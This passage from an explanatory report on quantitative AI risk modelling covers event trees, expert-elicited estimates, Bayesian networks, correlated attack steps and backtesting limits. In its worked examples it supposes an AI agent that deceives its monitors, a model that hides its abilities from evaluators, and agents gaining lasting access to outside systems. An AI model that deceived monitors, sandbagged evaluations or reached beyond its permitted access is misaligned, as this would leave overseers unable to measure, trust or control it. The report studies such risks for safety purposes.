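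Casper expects the model involved to be either a poorly protected commercial one or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that controls access to its model can filter requests, monitor users and block accounts, but someone who runs a modified open-weight model on their own computer avoids these barriers. The event tree therefore needs a separate branch for open-weight models, and even excellent results from tests of a commercial model's safeguards would not lower the estimated risk on that branch.

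The pre-mortem does not estimate how often either branch would occur. Casper says that "something's eventually going to happen" and that there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. This forecast is an expert's judgement based on trends in AI capabilities. Imagining an attack in detail can show which steps it would require, but not how many people will attempt it in a given year.

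## Combining the evidence in a risk model

Incidents, red-team tests and exercises each provide evidence about only a few steps of a pathway. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, an analyst has to put a number on every step, including those nobody has observed, and decide how the steps depend on one another. A risk model sets out these numbers and the rules for combining them. The few existing risk models for AI rely heavily on expert judgement.

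### The six-step method

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method. They designed it for several kinds of AI risk but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

1. The modellers choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a small, plausible set.
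2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it then does. They split the probability of success further into the steps of the attack.
3. They estimate all these quantities for attackers who get no real help from AI, using historical rates, incident reports and case studies. This is the baseline.
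4. They choose test scores that could indicate how much an AI model would help.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. A computer simulation combines the estimates.

The result for one scenario is a product:

**expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success**

With invented numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
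|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $4 million | about $12 million |

No single input rises by more than half, but the damage triples. Successful attacks that year rise from 20 to 54, but they would rise only to 30 if the number of attempts stayed at 1,000 instead of growing to 1,800. A developer that tested only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would therefore miss about 70% of the increase.

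Incidents affect this method's estimates mainly through the baseline. To check that reviewers would notice bad estimates, the modellers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and he could compare the estimates with many past attacks. Someone reviewing estimates for a loss of control would have much less evidence to compare them with.

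To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks over red-team tests, incident reports and uplift studies (which compare people's performance with and without AI). Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that researchers can run cheaply on every new model, whereas red-team tests and uplift studies are expensive and apply to one model at a time. Incident reports were too scarce, and old ones may not describe new models. The evidence closest to real harm therefore has little influence on the AI part of the estimate.

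Experts estimate what a model's benchmark performance implies about real-world risk. They might be told to suppose that a certain coding task is the hardest one a model can solve more than 90% of the time, then asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. For each of about five increasingly difficult tasks, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

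The modellers fit a Beta distribution to each expert's answers about a probability. For numbers of attackers or dollars of damage, they use a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where m is the most likely value. If the minimum damage is $100,000, the most likely is $200,000 and the maximum is $1.5 million, the mean is $400,000. An analyst who used only the most likely value would underestimate the expected damage by half.

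The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and combines them. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of the expected damage. Using one expert at a time preserves the fact that some experts are pessimistic about everything. If one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each and another gives them 50% each, the average chance that both steps happen is 13%. Mixing the two experts' answers at random would reduce it to 9%.

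### What the method found about cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures AI capability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing. The estimates were higher still for a future AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity drove the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

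Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The estimators explained this partly by reasoning that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the estimation itself, because the baseline ranges had long tails of high values, while the estimates with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical, which lowered the mean.

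The source of the estimates is a bigger concern. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

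On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although by assumption it could solve the easier ones too. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking it into account.

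The finding of seven out of nine therefore rests largely on one language model's estimates of how much language models help attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as identifying which attack steps most need better defences.

The "current" AI in these results also predates the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. The scenarios assume that attackers have got past the model's safeguards and that defenders do not adapt.

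Even accurate estimates of expected damage would not give the probability of a catastrophe. Expected damage of $100 million a year could come from 1,000 attacks a year that each cost $100,000, or from one $10 billion attack a century. Only the $10 billion attack would cross California's threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts estimate uncertainty about the average, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

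### Bayesian networks and probability bands

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies state their risk thresholds as probabilities and calculate them with Bayesian networks. By contrast, the companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds that a model either crosses or does not, using words that are open to interpretation, such as "meaningful" and "significant".

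A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to those it influences. A node for the success of a phishing attack might depend on the attacker's skill and the quality of the AI's writing. The analyst specifies a probability of success for every combination of the two. When evidence arrives about one node, software updates the probabilities of the others, including the nodes that influence it. For example, a successful attack raises the probability that the attacker was skilled.

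Murray and colleagues also combine their estimates with a Bayesian network, but a simplified one. It calculates the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but cannot be used to work out things such as how likely one step is if another has succeeded.

Jackson and colleagues would estimate the probability at each node from red-team results, historical data and expert opinion. They treat an expert's estimate as if it were based on a set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert gives a step a 10% probability with a weight of 20 cases, and a red-team test then succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. The combined estimate is (2 + 6) ÷ (20 + 20), or 20%. If the expert's estimate had a weight of 200 cases, the same test would raise it only to about 12%.

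Large networks need many probabilities. A node that depends on five others, each with three states, needs probabilities for 243 combinations. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poor at modeling an attacker and a defender who respond to each other.

Wisakanto and colleagues avoid exact probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, they place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, with bands wide enough to span orders of magnitude. Their suggested formula has three factors:

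**P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)**

Assessors start from a broad list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access rather than a few familiar attacks, and they document their assumptions. When evidence is weak, probability bands are less likely than single figures to overstate its precision. But if one band ends at 1%, estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% fall in different bands, so a small change in judgement can look like a large change in risk.

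The table shows where each kind of evidence could enter a risk model. The entries for exercises and for the banded method are inferences from how the methods work.

| | Six-step method | Bayesian network | Banded method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | choice of scenarios and baseline | starting values and later updates | how often people misuse a capability |
| Red-team tests | possible indicators, but benchmarks took their place | nodes for what the AI can do | whether the capability exists |
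| Exercises | damage when defenders respond badly | nodes for defence and response | whether misuse leads to harm |

### When steps share a cause

All three approaches can give badly wrong estimates if steps that look separate tend to occur together. Suppose a pathway has four steps, each with an overall probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the probability of all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.

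Now suppose a common cause is present 5% of the time, for example an agent that has learned to deceive its monitors. When it is present, each step has a probability of 0.9. To keep the overall probability of each step at 0.1, the probability without the common cause must be q, where:

**0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × q = 0.1, so q ≈ 0.058**

If the steps are independent once the analyst knows whether the cause is present, the probability of all four is:

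**0.05 × 0.9⁴ + 0.95 × 0.058⁴ ≈ 0.033**

This is about 330 times the result for independent steps. An analyst who tested each step separately would measure 0.1 for each and would not detect the dependence between them.

Multiplication still works if the analyst uses conditional probabilities:

| Step | Overall probability | Probability, given all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
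| 3 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The probabilities in the last column rise because each step that occurs makes it more likely that the common cause is present. That probability is 45% after one step and 93% after two. The product of the column is again 0.033.

In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the probability of each step, assuming the previous one had succeeded. This works if the experts imagine an attacker who has succeeded at every earlier step. If they consider only the previous step, every probability after the first is 0.44, and the product is about 0.008, a quarter of the correct figure.

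An analyst who can identify the common cause can give it its own node, with arrows to every step it affects. Murray and colleagues suggest this for attackers' skill, but they leave out other connections, such as that more people may attempt an attack once it succeeds more often. They also point out that weak testing could be a common cause of error. If evaluators fail to bring out a model's abilities, or the model hides them, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low.

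### Data quality and backtesting

Jackson and colleagues discussed these problems with 22 experts at a workshop and published the results in 2026. They report that most current models assume that their parameters are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware evade detection. Accounting for correlations takes a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45. In some cases, the estimates of the correlations are so uncertain that including them does not improve the model.

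The participants found weaknesses in every source of data. Models may recognise benchmarks, and developers may tailor models to them. Incident records often leave out what the AI contributed, and the usual software vulnerability databases do not record whether an attacker used AI. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate against.

Modellers normally test a risk model by backtesting, or comparing its predictions with past events. Flood models, for example, can be compared with flood records. Jackson and colleagues see no equivalent for AI catastrophes, because none has occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources disagree widely about damage. If two sources differ by a factor of three, a backtest might expose a tenfold error in the model but not a twofold one. Modellers are also losing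 the baseline of attacks made without AI, since attackers who don't use it will become hard to find.

Some parts of a model can still be tested. The workshop suggested comparing the model's estimates for single steps with the results of randomised trials, such as the one in which novices did laboratory work with and without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such trials take place. One of their ransomware models already predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect security companies would notice a rise that large.

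A correct prediction about ransomware would support the early steps of a cyber pathway, but it would be much weaker evidence about the chance that an attack causes $1 billion in damage. A model that predicts 1,000 ordinary attacks a year and one catastrophe every 1,000 years can pass a ten-year backtest on the attacks even if the true catastrophe rate is one every 100 years. At that rate, there would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe during the ten years.

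### Pathways nobody has listed

Workshop participants thought many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways that AI could cause harm. A standard way to allow for the rest in a Bayesian network is to add a leak term, the probability that an outcome occurs by a route the model leaves out. Suppose a model lists two routes by which attackers could enter a company, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 19%. Adding a 5% leak term raises the total chance of entry to 23%.

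Murray and colleagues set the term for unlisted routes to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that their list is incomplete. Any value would have been a guess, and zero is probably too low. Even in nuclear power, after decades of work, the regulator's models left out some sequences of failures seen at real plants.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including the causes and what might have stopped them. Insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing rare losses, then estimate the probability and damage of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. The writers and underwriters should be independent because people who have just invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its probability.

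This would help with pathways that someone can imagine but no incident has yet revealed, though it cannot show that the list is complete. Comparing lists from independent groups of writers could give a rough estimate of how many pathways are missing, using the same capture–recapture method that estimates unreported incidents. If one group lists 20 pathways and another lists 15, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 25, of which the groups have found 23. If they share only 3, the estimated total is 100. Both estimates would leave out pathways that neither group can imagine, and the underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements.

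### When judgement does most of the work

In a 2026 Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. These estimates mainly show what the experts believe, because they are not based on a record of past AI catastrophes.

The panel's estimates also do not give the chance that at least one catastrophe will occur, because that depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If a common cause triggered all of them together, it would be 10%.

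Events up to 2030 will partly test the panel's estimates. If the risks are independent, the estimates imply at most a 15% chance of reaching 2030 without any of the 18 catastrophes, so avoiding them all would be fairly strong evidence that the panel was too pessimistic. If the risks share a single cause, that chance could be almost 90%, and avoiding them all would be very weak evidence.

A panel of 272 people also provides less information than its size suggests. Experts read the same papers and react to the same incidents, and discussion can bring their answers closer together without adding data. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, the panel would be equivalent to about five independent experts, using the formula for games that share a scenario.

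### The dispute over false precision

Murray and colleagues published detailed numbers while warning readers not to base decisions on them. They argue that numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may have very different probabilities in mind. If one puts a step at 1% and the other at 30%, they can discuss that step and look for evidence about it. Numerical predictions are also easier to test. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its authors have to review it, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any result.

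This argument is convincing for frequent events but much less so for the last steps of a catastrophe. Experts can identify precisely how much they disagree about an unobserved step and still have no way to resolve the disagreement. Nuclear-war researchers have had this problem for decades.

Workshop participants worried that detailed models could give "a false sense of accuracy". A model with more steps needs more estimates, and when little evidence supports them, small changes in the assumptions can change the result greatly. A simulation can hide this sensitivity because it turns guesses into a smooth curve with a mean.

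In the invented event tree at the start, agents gained lasting access to outside systems 0.2 times a year, each time with an unknown probability p of causing a catastrophe. Suppose an analyst thinks p lies between one in a million and one in ten, and gives equal weight to each factor of ten in that range. The median rate is then one catastrophe in about 16,000 years, but the mean rate is one in about 580 years because the highest values of p dominate the average. Both figures correctly summarise the same opinion, so either could be reported.

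Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that a company releasing a model has implicitly judged the risk to be low enough, whether or not it publishes a number, and that outsiders cannot criticise an estimate they never see. Jackson and colleagues add that risk models are meant to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not to predict the future perfectly.

That reply is a better reason to publish the estimates for each step than to publish a single total. Readers need to know which numbers came from counts, which came from tests and which are opinions, and how much the result changes when the opinions do. In the example, the full range of p shows that the analyst knows very little about the last step, which a single figure of 16,000 or 580 years would not show.

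A model may still help a company choose precautions when its total is unreliable. In the same example, halving the rate at which agents gain lasting access would halve the expected rate of catastrophe whatever the value of p, as long as the precaution doesn't change p. The workshop participants also saw value in comparing several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different figures for yearly damage but all rank the same precaution first, a company has a reason to adopt it without knowing which figure is right.
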